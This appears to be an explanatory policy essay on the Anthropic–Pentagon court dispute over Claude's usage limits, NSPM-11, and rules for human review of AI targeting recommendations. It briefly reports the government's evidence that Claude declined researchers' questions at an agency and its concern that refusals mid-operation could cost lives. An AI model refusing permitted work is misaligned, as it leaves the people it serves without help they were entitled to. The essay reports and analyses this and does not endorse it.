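Anthropic argued publicly that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon held that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Its own concern about reliability was that Claude might refuse to help, and it argued that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government presented evidence that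 Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms.

The two sides disagreed only about lawful uses, since neither wanted unlawful ones. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that meet its requirements, while Anthropic's contract ruled out any use of Claude for autonomous warfare. NSPM-11 forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but Anthropic's ban also covered mass surveillance that a court might find lawful.

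Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| View of the Pentagon's motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Response to its refusal of a contract term |
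| Effect | Permanent injunction | Exclusion remains in force |

The difference in the laws explains much of the split. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting its reading of the narrower law. But the two courts also drew different conclusions about the Pentagon's motive from the same basic facts. The dissenting appeals judge thought the broader law, too, required malicious intent.

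The appeals court accepted that Claude could be a risk even if Anthropic meant no harm. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

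On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, one designation had been struck down, the other was still in force and no decision on the petition had been reported.

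Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He claimed that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, but the two prohibitions described in the court's opinion are much narrower. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although it had done so in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

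That use shows that Anthropic's limits had little to do with human review. The contract restricted what Claude could do without a person, but it set no standard for the person's review. A ban on autonomous warfare does not stop an officer from spending only a few seconds on a target that Claude has flagged before approving it.

A supplier would also find such a limit hard to enforce. It may not be able to see how officers use its model on a classified network, so it would depend on the customer's records or on the model refusing certain requests. Such refusals were part of the government's case against Anthropic.

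NSPM-11 goes further by requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without official approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a model on its own even if it had safety concerns. The government has a good reason for this, because a unit under fire cannot depend on software that a supplier might switch off. But this restriction leaves the checking to the armed forces and their overseers, so the wording of the official rules matters more.

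### What an inspector could verify

An inspector with full access to the records could check quite a lot under some of these rules, but very little about whether a person was able to catch errors:

| Rule | Does it cover decision support? | What an inspector could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly only within weapons | Senior approvals, weapon tests, displays, training | How much judgement is "appropriate" |
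| NSPM-11 | Yes | Training courses, testing methods, yearly reviews | How soon people must be able to intervene |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Responsible officer, risk assessments, approvals | Minimum time and maximum missed errors |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Training courses | Whether the training works |
| CCW mandate of 2026 | No, it concerns autonomous weapons | Nothing in an operation yet | Content and legal force |
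| US–China nuclear statement | Not explicitly | Nothing | The software that informs the decision |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Yes, but only for two prohibited uses | Records of use, if the customer shares them | How carefully a person reviews a target |

Several rules provide for approvals or training, but none sets a general minimum for decision time. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring useful information, because operators must be able to understand a weapon's controls and status. But an officer could understand the software and still not know that a recommendation is based on a nine-year-old satellite image.

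### Flexible wording or fixed minimums

Supporters of flexible wording can point out that no single minimum review time suits every weapon. The crew at the airbase with the cheaper radar had ten seconds to decide whether to jam a drone, so a rule requiring 30 seconds of human review would have forced them to let every drone through. But 30 seconds would be far too short for a strike on a building that has stood for decades.

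Fixed numbers also become outdated, and people can comply with them in form only. An officer can wait for a timer to run out without looking at the evidence. An enemy who learned the minimum delay could plan an attack around it. Flexible wording is easier to agree on. Governments that disagree about autonomous weapons can still sign a text that uses the word "appropriate", and the law of war already relies on words such as "feasible". A fixed number also cannot determine in every case whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. Gary Corn, the former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into the school strike in Iran would ask that question.

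Flexible wording is weak because it lets the people under pressure to act quickly decide how much checking is appropriate. A headquarters can cut its average review from ten minutes to five, and later to one, without breaching any limit an inspector could cite. After a strike, investigators have to argue about whether one minute was reasonable when they already know the outcome.

Minimum review times are probably the least useful kind of fixed requirement. Under a one-minute minimum, one officer could review 1,000 targets in under 17 hours. The rule would have prohibited the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described, but he could have spent the extra 40 seconds listening to the same voice recording.

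Requiring a minimum amount of information before approval would be more likely to expose an outdated record like the one at Minab. For example, a rule could require anyone approving a fixed site in a planned strike to first open an image of it from the past year. The software could record who opened the image and when, and an inspector could check thousands of approvals automatically. The rule would not guarantee that the officer studied the image, and it would not help when the target is a moving vehicle.

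Measured performance would be even more convincing, because it shows whether people catch errors, however they do it. But it is also the most expensive to obtain. A single limit on missed errors would also be hard to justify for all systems, since missing 5% might be tolerable in a tool that sorts supply requests but not in one that identifies people to kill.

Governments could instead require every programme to state the same things but let the numbers vary. Before using a decision-support system, its owner would have to write down the minimum decision time, the evidence the reviewer must see, and the highest acceptable rates of missed errors and wrongly rejected recommendations. A senior official would sign these figures, and inspectors with security clearance could compare them with the logs and test results. A programme could still set a careless limit, but a legislature could then ask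 who chose it and why.

Such limits would be most useful when a government is buying a system, because better equipment can still give the crew more time. In an emergency, a commander could waive the limit and report the waiver, much as the Pentagon can already waive parts of Directive 3000.09. If a unit reported waivers every week, its inspectors would know that the limit was wrong or the system was unsuitable for the job.
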